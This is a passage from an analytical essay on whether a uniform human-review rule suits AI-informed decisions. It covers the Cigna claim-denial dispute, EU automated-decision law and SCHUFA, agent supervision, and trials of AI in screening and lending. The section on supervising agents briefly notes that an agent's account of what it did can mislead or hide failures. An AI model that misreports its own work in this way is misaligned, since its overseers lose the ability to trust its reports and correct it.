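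Users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems in about two years, and platforms reversed 30 per cent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). That is around 226,000 complaints a day, or about 1 per cent of the 21 million daily decisions in the database. The share is very close to the one in the example above, although the two figures cover different periods and the match is partly luck. Reviewing those complaints would take about 1,100 reviewers at two minutes each, and fewer than 6,000 at ten minutes each.

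The 30 per cent reversal rate shows that review on request can correct mistakes on a very large scale, with a small fraction of the work of re-deciding everything. It doesn't mean that platforms get 30 per cent of all their decisions wrong, because people who complain are more likely to have a good case than people who don't.

Outside review is much rarer. In the first half of 2025, dispute bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platforms' decisions in 52 per cent of the cases they closed. These bodies also depend on the platforms for evidence. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) reports that in the vast majority of its cases about suspended accounts, platforms were unable or unwilling to supply the content it needed to review the decision independently.

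### Review at 1.2 seconds

If an organisation doesn't hire enough qualified people, a rule that one of them must approve every decision might lead to approvals with little real review, as a dispute about the American health insurer Cigna suggests. In many US states, a company doctor must review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported that the company had built a system, PxDx, that let its doctors reject claims without opening the patient's file. According to company documents, doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

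A former Cigna doctor described the process as "click and submit" and said it took ten seconds to do 50 claims, Becker's reported in *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. One medical director denied about 60,000 claims in a month, according to a passage from the investigation reprinted by Public Citizen, a consumer group. If the director worked 20 days that month and spent 400 minutes a day reviewing claims, that leaves at most eight seconds for each denied claim.

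Reviewing 300,000 denials takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each. At two minutes each it would take 10,000 hours, or about 38 doctors working full time for the two months. That would have been expensive, but a company whose plans covered 18 million people could have afforded it. So if the reported figure is right, volume alone doesn't explain why the reviews were so brief. It made proper review expensive, and the company chose a cheaper kind.

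Cigna disputes this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side set out its case, the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said that PxDx speeds up approval of covered services and refers claims to a doctor when the diagnosis code doesn't match its coverage policy for the procedure, and that the doctor looks at the codes, the policy and other basic information before signing. Cigna also said that its letters explain how to appeal and that its doctors can and do overturn denials when they receive better information. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

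The patients suing Cigna call the doctors' role superficial rubber-stamping and argue that California law requires a licensed physician, not a computer, to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. The dispute over how many seconds doctors spend on each claim rests on a disagreement about how much discretion these decisions involve. A quick check with an appeal afterwards might be sensible if a claim fails whenever two codes don't match, but a doctor has to open the file if each claim calls for medical judgement about a particular patient.

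No court has yet decided who is right. On 31 March 2025, a federal judge in California let a reduced case go ahead. MLex's *Cigna must face trimmed US case over use of AI* (2025) reported that the judge found the patients had adequately alleged a breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in plan members' interests. The judge dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits, removed three of the six named plaintiffs, and allowed two of the remaining three to continue with a claim under California's unfair competition law.

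One of those two left the case on 12 August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), so two named plaintiffs remain and only one has the state claim. Later that month both sides were still gathering evidence, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties proposed that the plaintiffs ask the court by 29 October to let them represent a wider class of patients, and that the last written argument on that question be due in March 2027. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

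Time pressure can weaken review even when a doctor opens the file. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes the experience of Debby Day, a former medical director who worked on requests to approve treatment. Day said that Cigna timed its doctors and that her bosses told her to work faster. In one file, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day noticed and corrected the mistake, which would otherwise have led to a denial. Human review ought to catch small clerical errors like this one, but it can do so only if the reviewer has time to read the file.

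### A simple model of what one rule costs

A rule could avoid empty review by setting a minimum time for each case, but that minimum is hard to choose. The following model is an illustration and does not use measurements of real decisions.

Suppose each kind of decision has a best review time. Less time lets mistakes through, and more time causes delay and wastes the reviewer's effort. Suppose also that the loss grows with the square of the distance from the best time, so that being 20 minutes out is four times as bad as being ten minutes out. If *b* is the best time for one kind of decision and *t* is the time the law requires for all of them, the loss for that kind is proportional to (*t* − *b*)². Averaged over every kind, this comes to:

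average loss ∝ (*t* − mean of the best times)² + variance of the best times

The legislature controls only *t*. It can make the first term zero by setting *t* equal to the mean. The second term, the variance, measures how spread out the best times are, and it remains under any single rule because no choice of *t* reduces it.

Suppose three equally common kinds of decision have best review times of 0, 10 and 50 minutes. The first might be a card payment that a text message can settle, and the last a difficult medical case. The best uniform time is the mean, 20 minutes, which is wrong by 20, 10 and 30 minutes. Squaring those errors gives losses of 400, 100 and 900, an average of about 467. With no review at all, the average loss would be about 867, so the best uniform rule still leaves more than half of it.

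Some kinds of decision are much rarer than others, which makes the uniform rule worse for the rare ones. If 98 per cent of decisions need no review time, 1 per cent need ten minutes and 1 per cent need 50, the best uniform time falls to 36 seconds. The average loss also falls, to about 26, because nearly every decision now gets close to the time it needs. A government that judged the rule by its average loss would therefore think the rule was working well, even though the difficult medical case gets 36 seconds instead of 50 minutes.

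The squared loss is a convenient assumption but probably a wrong one, because it treats ten minutes too few as exactly as bad as ten minutes too many, when missing a tumour is plainly worse than wasting a radiologist's time. A legislature could give more weight to the serious cases, which would raise the uniform review time and waste more effort on the trivial ones. The model also covers only review time, and its averaging can't be applied to the choice between an employee and a tribunal, which has no midpoint. Finally, it assumes a fixed list of decisions, although a new kind of decision could change both the mean and the variance.

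### When variety makes no difference

Variety among decisions matters only if it changes the review that people need, so the Commission's appeal to breadth is not sufficient on its own. In the model, if a thousand kinds of decision all need 20 minutes of review, the variance in review time is zero and one rule suits them all perfectly.

The five cases, however, need different reviews, and the clearest difference is in timing. Delaying a benefit suspension until an official has looked at it protects the recipient, but when a card payment is held for review, the delay is what the customer would complain about. Because the same requirement protects one person and harms the other, a legislature can't compromise between them as it could between ten minutes and 50 minutes.

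Two such cases are enough to defeat this rule, so the argument depends less on the breadth of AI-informed decisions than the Commission's wording suggests. A wide range of decisions only makes it more likely that some will have conflicting requirements. A legislature would have to check for such conflicts again with any other rule. For instance, a requirement to tell people how to complain wouldn't cause trouble in any of the five cases, but it isn't a complete form of review.

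Variety also doesn't show that the law needs a separate form of review for every decision. If the legislature in the model writes two rules, one of five minutes for the first two kinds of decision and one of 50 minutes for the third, the average loss drops from about 467 to about 17. The second rule removes 96 per cent of the loss, so a third could remove at most the remaining 4 per cent. The numbers are invented, but when cases fall into clusters, a few categories commonly provide most of the benefit.

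Sorting decisions into categories creates its own problems, because somebody has to assign each decision to a category, and organisations will prefer the one with the lightest review. Cigna would presumably class its claims as quick checks of codes against a policy, while its patients would class them as medical judgements. A court would have to settle the classification before anyone knew how long a doctor should spend on the file.

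## Why the range of decisions cannot be fixed in advance

Even a good set of categories may not last, because organisations keep finding new uses for AI. The Australian Human Rights Commission's second premise was that the range of AI-informed decisions could grow almost without limit. This growth matters only if the new kinds of decision need a different review from the old ones.

Adding one new kind of decision can greatly change the results of the simple model of review times. The model's three kinds of decision needed 0, 10 and 50 minutes, so the best uniform time was 20 minutes and the variance, or unavoidable average loss, was about 467. If a fourth, equally common kind needs 200 minutes, such as a decision about whether to take a child into care, the best uniform time rises to 65 minutes and the variance to 6,425, nearly 14 times as high. Reviewers would then spend over an hour on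 cases that need no review and only about a third of the time needed on decisions about taking a child into care.

But if the fourth kind of decision had needed 20 minutes, the variance would have fallen to 350, because the existing rule would have suited it exactly. In this example, a new kind of decision that needs less than about 45 minutes doesn't increase the average loss. So the premise that the range will grow supports the Commission's conclusion only if some of the new kinds are unusual, which depends on how the range grows.

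### Three ways the range can grow

People can start using AI in new fields, as when a landlord starts using it to choose tenants. A statute can cover these new uses fairly easily if it defines its scope by a decision's effect on a person, as the Commission did, instead of listing industries.

AI can also move from advising to deciding in a field where people already use it, without any visible change. A lender might buy credit scores as one consideration among several and find, five years later, that its staff refuse everyone who scores under 600. The software is the same and nobody chose to automate lending, but a law limited to solely automated decisions may now apply. A looser trigger, such as Colorado's "materially influence" test, might apply sooner, though someone would still have to judge how much influence is material.

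One decision can also become a series of smaller ones. Where an employee used to read a claim and decide it, a system may now take 300 steps, and it isn't obvious which of them is the decision.

European law has had decades to deal with the first two of these changes. Its rule on automated decisions began in France in 1978, and EU legislators have since written two versions of it.

### What the drafters had in mind

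The French government set up a commission on computing and civil liberties in 1974, after a public outcry over SAFARI, a plan to use one identifying number for each citizen across all public files. The commission thought of computing mostly as very large administrative files. The Commission Informatique et libertés (1975) reported that health insurers' automated files held ten million names and would eventually hold thirty million. It found few actual violations of liberty and worried more that people might in future defer to computers because of their reputation for never making mistakes. It also worried that officials who couldn't analyze a planning model could challenge it only with common sense, so the specialists who built it might end up making the decision.

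The commission also warned against writing technical detail into law, because a law based on passing techniques would soon be out of date, and even its vocabulary would age within a few years. It added that complex operations mix computerised and human phases, and that rules for only the computerised ones would lead to absurd results.

France's 1978 Act barred courts from basing a judgement of someone's conduct on any automated profile of that person. Other public bodies and private organisations could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) reports that the government's bill covered only courts and public administration, and that parliament added private organisations. Legislators had heard of "crime coefficients" in the United States and feared that people would use computers to escape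 responsibility. But Djeffal thinks they were imagining a distant future more than regulating any particular system.

Few countries copied the French rule before the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive extended it to all member states. When the European Commission first proposed a version in 1990, it worried that powerful institutions would judge people by their "data shadow", the picture of them in stored records. In 1992 it feared that officials would not question the results of expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from specialists' knowledge, because those results looked objective. It still wrote that this "may become a major problem in future".

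Article 15 of the Directive gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions, but only if four conditions were met: there was a decision, it affected the person legally or significantly, it rested solely on automated processing, and the processing evaluated something personal, such as creditworthiness or performance at work. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, compared this right to a house of cards because it did not apply if any one condition failed.

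Ordinary cases were hard to classify. Bygrave thought Article 15 did not cover a cash machine's refusal to pay out because the account was empty, but did cover a refusal based on an automated analysis of someone's payment history. It was unclear whether the article covered a pension decision based on income and assets. It was also unclear whether changing a web page's advertisements to suit a visitor's browsing history counted as a "decision", though Bygrave leaned towards thinking it did.

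When the EU replaced the Directive with the GDPR in 2016, automated profiling was already in commercial use, and drafters considered both its harms and its benefits. The European Parliament wanted to cover decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing. The final Article 22 kept "solely" but dropped the Directive's condition that the processing evaluate something personal, although some commentators still treat that condition as implied.

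Old rules have covered new kinds of decisions better than we might expect. A rule that French legislators wrote with government files in mind also applied to online lending, which they could not have foreseen. But that rule mainly settled which decisions needed a person, and the person's role changed with each version. In 1978 someone had to take part in the decision itself. The 1995 Directive allowed some automated decisions if, for example, the affected person could put their point of view. The GDPR added a right to obtain human intervention and contest the result. The words "solely" and "decision" remained, and whether they apply depends on how organisations divide up their work.

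### When a credit score is a decision

In Germany, a lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a company that scores people's creditworthiness. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection authority in the state of Hesse, which refused to order SCHUFA to comply. She then went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

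The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) held that producing a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 if lenders draw strongly on the score. Before the ruling, everyone accepted that Article 22 covers refusals of credit and that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, but a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) noted that it was less clear whether a score could be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the court read the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score leads banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

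The CJEU was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ would have had no right to get information from SCHUFA about the logic of an automated decision, because SCHUFA would not have made one. The bank could not have given her that information either, because a lender generally doesn't have it.

The judgment therefore extended the rule to a company that doesn't lend money. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency, as well as the lender, must now comply with Article 22. Scoring of this kind is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The Wiesbaden court doubted that the German statute on scoring was adequate, since it regulated how companies use scores but not how they produce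 them.

The drafters already knew the basic technique of credit scoring. In a 1992 passage that Bygrave quotes, the European Commission described how a lender could approve loans automatically but, after a bad score, might delay its answer until it had done a "flesh and blood" study of the case. This suggests that the same organisation would score the applicant and study the case. But in *SCHUFA* two companies split the work, so the old wording no longer fitted.

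The split also affects who can review what. A SCHUFA employee can correct a wrong entry but can't grant the loan. A bank employee who can grant it may not know why the score is low. A full review of OQ's case would need both employees.

The court's test also makes SCHUFA's obligations depend on how its clients use its scores. If one bank refuses nearly everyone with a low score and another treats it as one of ten factors, then on the court's reasoning the score may be a decision for the first bank's customers but not for the second's. A change in how the second bank's staff work could make the score a decision there too, even if SCHUFA changed nothing.

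### Which step should someone review?

In OQ's case, only the score and the refusal were candidates for the decision. With an AI agent, which chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal, there may be hundreds of candidates. Bygrave wrote in 2000 that software agents might become so autonomous that it would be hard to link their behaviour to any particular person, but that the law could probably still find someone to hold responsible. That seems right, but a reviewer who knows who is responsible still has to work out which of the agent's steps to examine.

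Suppose a council uses an agent to process applications for emergency housing, and one application takes 300 steps. At step 40 the agent misreads a hospital letter and marks the case as not urgent, so nobody telephones the applicant. At step 120 it sends a request for proof of income to her old email address. At step 300 it closes the case because she hasn't replied within 14 days. Under the council's rules, staff should close a case when there is no reply, so a reviewer who looks only at the last step will find nothing wrong.

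Reviewing each of the agent's 300 steps for two minutes would take ten hours. Reviewing ten of them would take 20 minutes, but someone must choose the ten, and they might overlook a step such as sending an email because it doesn't look like a decision. Small error rates also add up. If each step is right 99.9 per cent of the time and errors are independent, all 300 steps will be right in only about 74 per cent of cases. The other 26 per cent won't all have wrong outcomes, because many of the errors would be harmless and the agent might correct some of them. But a reviewer can't infer much about the whole case from a few steps that look fine.

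A lawyer might argue, by analogy with *SCHUFA*, that marking the case as not urgent was a decision because later steps drew strongly on it. The analogy is imperfect because the CJEU was closing a legal gap that arose when the process was split between two companies, whereas the council holds all the information itself. And if every influential step counted as a decision, the applicant could have dozens to contest without knowing which one kept her from getting a home.

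It might be better to start from her complaint and work backwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and proposes an auditable record that connects them, from the source data to the eventual effect. With such a record, a reviewer who learned that the applicant never received the email could find the old address fairly quickly. The record wouldn't be enough if the agent had done something irreversible, such as giving her room to someone else. The council would want a person to approve that step beforehand.

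### How people supervise agents now

Many agents already pause to ask the user for permission to continue. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review research on this arrangement in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and argue that current designs weaken the supervision they depend on. People who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. To judge a request properly, they may need to follow the agent's written reasoning, its plans, its choice of tools and its exchanges with other software, but the agent produces this material faster than they can read it. Even a simple question, such as why the agent changed its plan, can be impossible to answer.

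Even experienced software developers took shortcuts when they supervised coding agents, according to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite. Some treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, or assumed that code was correct because it had passed its tests. These are sensible ways to save time, but an agent's account of what it did can be misleading or conceal failures. A supervisor who relies on that account may therefore miss the cases that need attention.

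Mitchell and colleagues also expect supervisors to get worse over time. They cite Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", in which the operator gets less practice as a system takes over more of the work, and is less able to step in when it fails. Their remedies include deliberate pauses at important points, training, and rotating staff before they tire.

This is a position paper, and much of its direct evidence about agents comes from programming, including developers' own accounts of their work. It doesn't establish how often a supervisor approves a harmful step, or whether a trained benefits official would do better. A programmer supervising a coding agent is also the person who wants the code, while the housing applicant is outside the process and nobody asks for her approval. So the evidence is much less informative about review requested by an affected person than about approval of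 every step.

### Laws that cover what nobody foresaw

Some laws work very well in new situations. Negligence law broadly requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others, and a court can apply it to a delivery drone without a statute about drones. If an employer rejects someone because of her race, discrimination law applies whether the employer used a manager, a spreadsheet or an AI system. Our inability to list future decisions therefore seems a poor reason not to regulate them.

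Allens Hub relied on this feature of existing law in its submission to the Australian Human Rights Commission. It argued that decision-making methods will continue to evolve and that reformers should take account of rules that already protect people whatever technology is involved. Special rights for AI-informed decisions might also encourage people to claim that AI affected a decision when the connection was slight.

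Negligence law sets a level of care and discrimination law prohibits certain treatment or outcomes, but neither prescribes a procedure. A hospital might take reasonable care by having two radiologists read each scan, or by having one radiologist work with a well-tested system, and a court can decide afterwards whether that was enough. A statute that required two radiologists would be clearer, but it would be unsuitable if a new system proved better than the second radiologist.

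Djeffal thinks Article 22 can adapt in a similar way, because it requires suitable measures to protect people's rights and treats human intervention as only one of them. For example, tax authorities use automated systems to select returns for investigation. Explaining how a system selects returns could help people avoid being investigated, so independent oversight might protect taxpayers better than an explanation to each of them. Djeffal concludes that fixing a list of measures in advance would make Article 22 less effective.

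This reply is enough to defend the Commission's narrow conclusion about one form of review, but not to show that legislation can't cover decisions nobody has thought of yet. A duty to take reasonable care over AI-informed decisions would cover them, though a refused applicant would learn little from it about who will look at her case or when.

### Keeping a law up to date

A legislature that wants more precision can let someone else revise the details. The Commission Informatique et libertés recommended something like this in 1975. It said legislators should set objectives, be wary of detailed regulations, and provide a way to observe new uses of computing and propose protections against them. Allens Hub suggested a "horizon scanning agency" that would look for laws that technological change had made uncertain, too broad or too narrow. Courts also update laws, but only when somebody brings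 a case, and they can be slow. For example, OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023.

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, has a more formal way to cover new uses. An annex lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. Article 7 allows the European Commission to add a use without a new law, although the European Parliament or the Council can object. The use must fall within an area already on the list and pose at least as great a risk as the uses already there.

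The European Commission can add uses to the EU AI Act's high-risk list more quickly than ordinary legislation could, but this power has limits. The Commission can't add a whole new area. It must consider, among other factors, whether a use has already caused harm, so uses may tend to be added only after harm occurs. The Act also classifies systems largely by their intended purpose, which is awkward for a general-purpose agent that someone might ask to plan a holiday one day and screen tenants the next. And adding a use to the list applies the Act's existing requirements for high-risk systems to it, without creating new ones to suit it.

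In the model, that last limit makes the outcome considerably worse. The table compares four ways to respond when the 200-minute decisions arrive and the law requires 20 minutes of review for the three older kinds.

| Response | Older kinds | New kind | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the new kind outside the law | 20 minutes | No review | 10,350 |
| Apply the existing rule to it | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 8,450 |
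| Reset one time for everything | 65 minutes | 65 minutes | 6,425 |
| Write a separate rule for it | 20 minutes | 200 minutes | 350 |

Adding a use to a list is most like applying the existing rule, which removes less than a fifth of the loss. Resetting the uniform time does better on average, but makes the loss on the three older kinds of decision more than five times as large. A separate rule removes almost all of the loss. The AI Act's oversight requirements are more flexible than a fixed number of minutes, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the Act. Still, a regulator that can only add decisions to a list can't give the childcare cases their 200 minutes.

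## Decisions people make less well without AI

Giving difficult cases more review time helps only if the reviewer can do something useful with it. The Australian Human Rights Commission's third premise was that people can't yet make some decisions more accurately without AI's help. Where that is true, a reviewer who decides without using the system's output will usually do no better than the system, and may do worse.

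Read literally, the premise that people can't decide more accurately without AI holds even when a person and a system are right equally often. Such a tie is no reason to keep people out of a review, so the cases that matter are those in which people working alone are less accurate than the system.

### Three ways people fall short

Some tasks are beyond people altogether. A cardiologist can't reliably see from an ordinary heart tracing how strongly the heart is pumping, but some AI systems can estimate it. People can do other tasks, such as forecasting which borrowers will repay, but they make more mistakes without AI. There are also tasks that people do well, but not fast enough or in large enough numbers, such as checking a bank's payments for signs of money laundering.

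The effect of a review requirement depends on why people do worse without AI. If a law requires a fresh human decision on a task people can't do, reviewers will guess. If people can do the task, but less accurately than the system, they will make real decisions with more errors. But when the obstacle is speed or volume, a careful person with an hour to spare might well decide a single case more accurately than the system. The Commission's premise about accuracy is then strictly false, and human review of the few cases that people contest may work well.

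The idea that a calculation can predict better than an expert is much older than modern AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared experts' forecasts with those of simple statistical formulas on questions such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas did as well or better in nearly every study. In 2000 Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such comparisons and found the formulas about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in a third to nearly half of the studies, and experts in 6 to 16 per cent.

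Many of these formulas only added up a few weighted scores. One advantage was that they gave a fact the same weight every time.

### Signals people do not perceive

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Doctors use it to find problems such as an irregular rhythm. To learn how well the heart pumps, they use ultrasound to measure the ejection fraction, which is the share of blood in the main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. Researchers can train a neural network on ECGs from patients who also had the ultrasound, so that it learns which ECG patterns go with a weak heart.

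*Precision Medicine for Electrocardiogram Interpretation* reports that an AI network tested in 2019 on more than 50,000 ECGs from the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, identified 86.3 per cent of the weak hearts and correctly cleared 85.7 per cent of the others. A randomised trial of the method followed, with 120 primary care teams and 22,641 patients. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* reports that teams given the AI result diagnosed a low ejection fraction, a sign of a weak heart, in 2.1 per cent of patients, compared with 1.6 per cent under usual care.

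Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, combined that trial with one in a Taiwanese hospital and a smaller one among pregnant and postpartum women in Nigeria. AI screening led to 36 per cent more diagnoses, or about one extra for every 204 people screened. They describe the certainty of this evidence as high in the text but rate it low in a table, partly because the doctors knew whether they had an AI result. The lower rating seems fairer. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* points out that neither of the two large trials was designed to show that earlier diagnosis helps patients.

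A reviewer can't tell from the tracing whether the network is right, but can order an ultrasound. Among patients who had one after an alert, it confirmed a weak heart in about 20 per cent in the American trial and 34 per cent in the Taiwanese one, so this check is well worth making. A reviewer can also check that the tracing belongs to the right patient. Patients whom the network wrongly clears are harder to protect, because the screening is meant to avoid the expense of giving everyone an ultrasound.

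### Forecasts from many weak clues

Income, existing debts, past payments, the value of the car and many other clues help predict whether someone will repay a car loan, but each is weak by itself. People tend to concentrate on a few of them. A system that has processed thousands of past loans can estimate how much weight each clue deserves. Fraud detection is similar, with clues such as an unusual amount, a new device or an odd time of day.

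After a large American car lender introduced automated underwriting in 2013, it randomly sent about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships either to the system or to its human underwriters. Of these, 140,000 became loans. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) found in *Rise of the Machines* that the system's loans were 10.2 per cent more profitable and 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, a relative fall of 6.8 per cent. These figures imply that roughly 22 per cent of the system's loans defaulted, against 23.5 per cent of the underwriters'. Jansen and colleagues explain in a later version of the paper that the system used an equation with weights from a regression, a standard statistical method.

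The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that human underwriters and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The underwriters fell behind as loans became riskier and more complex.

Some of the gap came from the underwriters' motives rather than their ability. The lender restricted high-risk loans worth more than 125 per cent of the car's value. Underwriters who wanted to win business had a reason to favour risky borrowers just under that limit, and they offered these borrowers lower interest rates than the system did. After three years, the system's loans just below the limit had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans. A lender might close part of that gap without any AI by changing its underwriters' incentives.

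The experiment also can't show whether the system or the underwriters wrongly refused more people, because only loans that went ahead have an outcome. This matters for review because refused applicants are the most likely to ask for one. A reviewer could still find that the system had misread an applicant's income, or learn something about her that was not in the file. But a reviewer who has only the facts used in the equation probably won't forecast repayment any better.

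### Choices among very many combinations

Someone who needs a kidney may have a willing relative whose blood or tissue type doesn't match. Kidney exchanges solve this by swapping donors between such pairs. With 200 pairs there are 19,900 conceivable two-way swaps and more than 2.6 million three-way ones. Most are medically impossible, but choosing one of the rest can rule out others, because each donor can give only one kidney.

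Taking the first good match can lead to fewer transplants. Suppose pair A can swap with B or C, and B can also swap with D. Matching A with B produces two transplants, but matching A with C and B with D produces four. In a pool of hundreds, nobody can see all such consequences. The computer scientists Abraham, Blum and Sandholm proved in 2007 that finding the best plan is computationally hard when the exchange limits the length of its swaps, as real ones do. They also wrote an algorithm that could find it in simulated pools of 10,000 pairs. Not everyone would call this optimisation software AI, but the Commission's loose definition could include it.

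Checking a kidney exchange plan is much easier than finding one. Laboratory staff can test each proposed donor's blood against the recipient's, and a surgeon can reject an unsuitable kidney. A patient who repeatedly goes unmatched could ask someone to check her records. She might also object that the exchange gives too little priority to patients who are hard to match, but better software can't resolve that objection because it concerns what the software should optimize.

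### Responses faster than people can act

A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres every second. If its driver takes a second and a half to react, it will go about 21 metres before the brakes come on. Automatic emergency braking removes most of that delay.

In a 2017 study, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, compared police-reported crash rates for cars with and without such systems. Cars with a collision warning had 27 per cent fewer crashes in which they ran into the vehicle ahead, and cars that also braked by themselves had 50 per cent fewer. More careful drivers may have chosen cars with these systems, which could explain some of the difference from cars with neither. Still, we would expect automatic braking to bring a larger reduction if some drivers get the warning too late to use it.

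Electricity grids have relied on the same principle for much longer. When a fallen line causes a fault, a protective relay can trigger a circuit breaker to cut the current in around a tenth of a second. Most relays follow fixed electrical limits and don't use machine learning. Their actions also rarely concern a particular person, so they are only marginally relevant here. But blocking a card payment involves the same problem of timing.

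No reviewer can approve a car's automatic braking before it happens. Afterwards, an engineer can study the sensor recordings, work out whether the car braked for a real obstacle or a shadow, and change the settings for every car of that model. Someone injured when a car brakes for no reason needs compensation rather than a new decision.

### Volumes no staff could read

Banks have to look for signs of money laundering in their customers' payments. HSBC has said it screens about 900 million transactions a month. Reviewing each one for a minute would take more than 110,000 full-time staff. Instead, software scores all the transactions and passes a small fraction of them to investigators. Google Cloud, which supplied HSBC's newer system, says it found two to four times as much genuinely suspicious activity as the previous one, with over 60 per cent fewer alerts. These are a vendor's figures,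 and they compare one piece of software with another. Nobody has tested the software against people who read every transaction, because that would take too many staff.

An investigator who takes up an alert can find out things that the software can't, such as that a sudden large payment came from the sale of a house. Staff can also examine a random sample of transactions that raised no alert. Hearing the customer's side is harder than in most reviews, because many countries forbid banks to tell a customer that they have reported her. She may know only that the bank has closed her account. A form of review that relies on the affected person's objections would therefore work badly here, even if the bank had unlimited staff.

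### The MASAI trial

Breast screening is a difficult visual task that radiologists must repeat many times. Many programmes require two radiologists to interpret each mammogram, a breast X-ray. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week, most with no signs of cancer. The Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) is the best test so far of what AI adds.

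Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

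*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that an early safety analysis of the trial's first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among all participants, the figures were 6.4 and 5.0, a 29 per cent increase that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent. In the early analysis, 1.5 per cent of women in each group had a false alarm.

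Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The number of cancers that come to light between screenings also matters, because these interval cancers include some that radiologists missed, and they tend to be more aggressive. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without.

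Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12 per cent fewer interval cancers with AI support, 82 compared with 93. The count is correct, but the trial's margin of error runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The researchers set out to show that AI support was no more than 20 per cent worse, and they did. Screening with AI support also caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent for standard screening, a statistically significant difference. The improvement did not extend to in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer.

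The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), though the researchers present these differences only descriptively. They did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many women were treated for a cancer that would never have caused them problems.

MASAI is strong evidence that radiologists screen mammograms less well without AI. It doesn't show that AI could do the job alone, because a radiologist read every mammogram in both groups. Standard screening used two readers for every mammogram, while the AI group used a second reader only for the riskiest ones and found more cancers with much less work. The AI's marks on suspicious areas probably account for part of the gain, but giving every case the same amount of human review was still the less successful rule, even within this one narrow type of decision.

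### AI and experts in diagnosis

Most of the evidence on AI working alone comes from running systems on old cases. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran a Google system on the mammograms of 115,973 women from five British screening services. Of the women whose cancer doctors found within 39 months, the system had flagged 54.1 per cent and the first human reader 43.7 per cent. Both figures look low because many of the cancers appeared only at the next screening, three years later. The system would also have called back more women, 6.5 per cent compared with 5.5 per cent.

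The researchers also simulated replacing the second reader with the system. This arrangement caught 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, but missed 40 that they had caught. British screening services can't adopt it because the national programme requires two human readers. That rule made sense when a second person was the best available check on the first reader.

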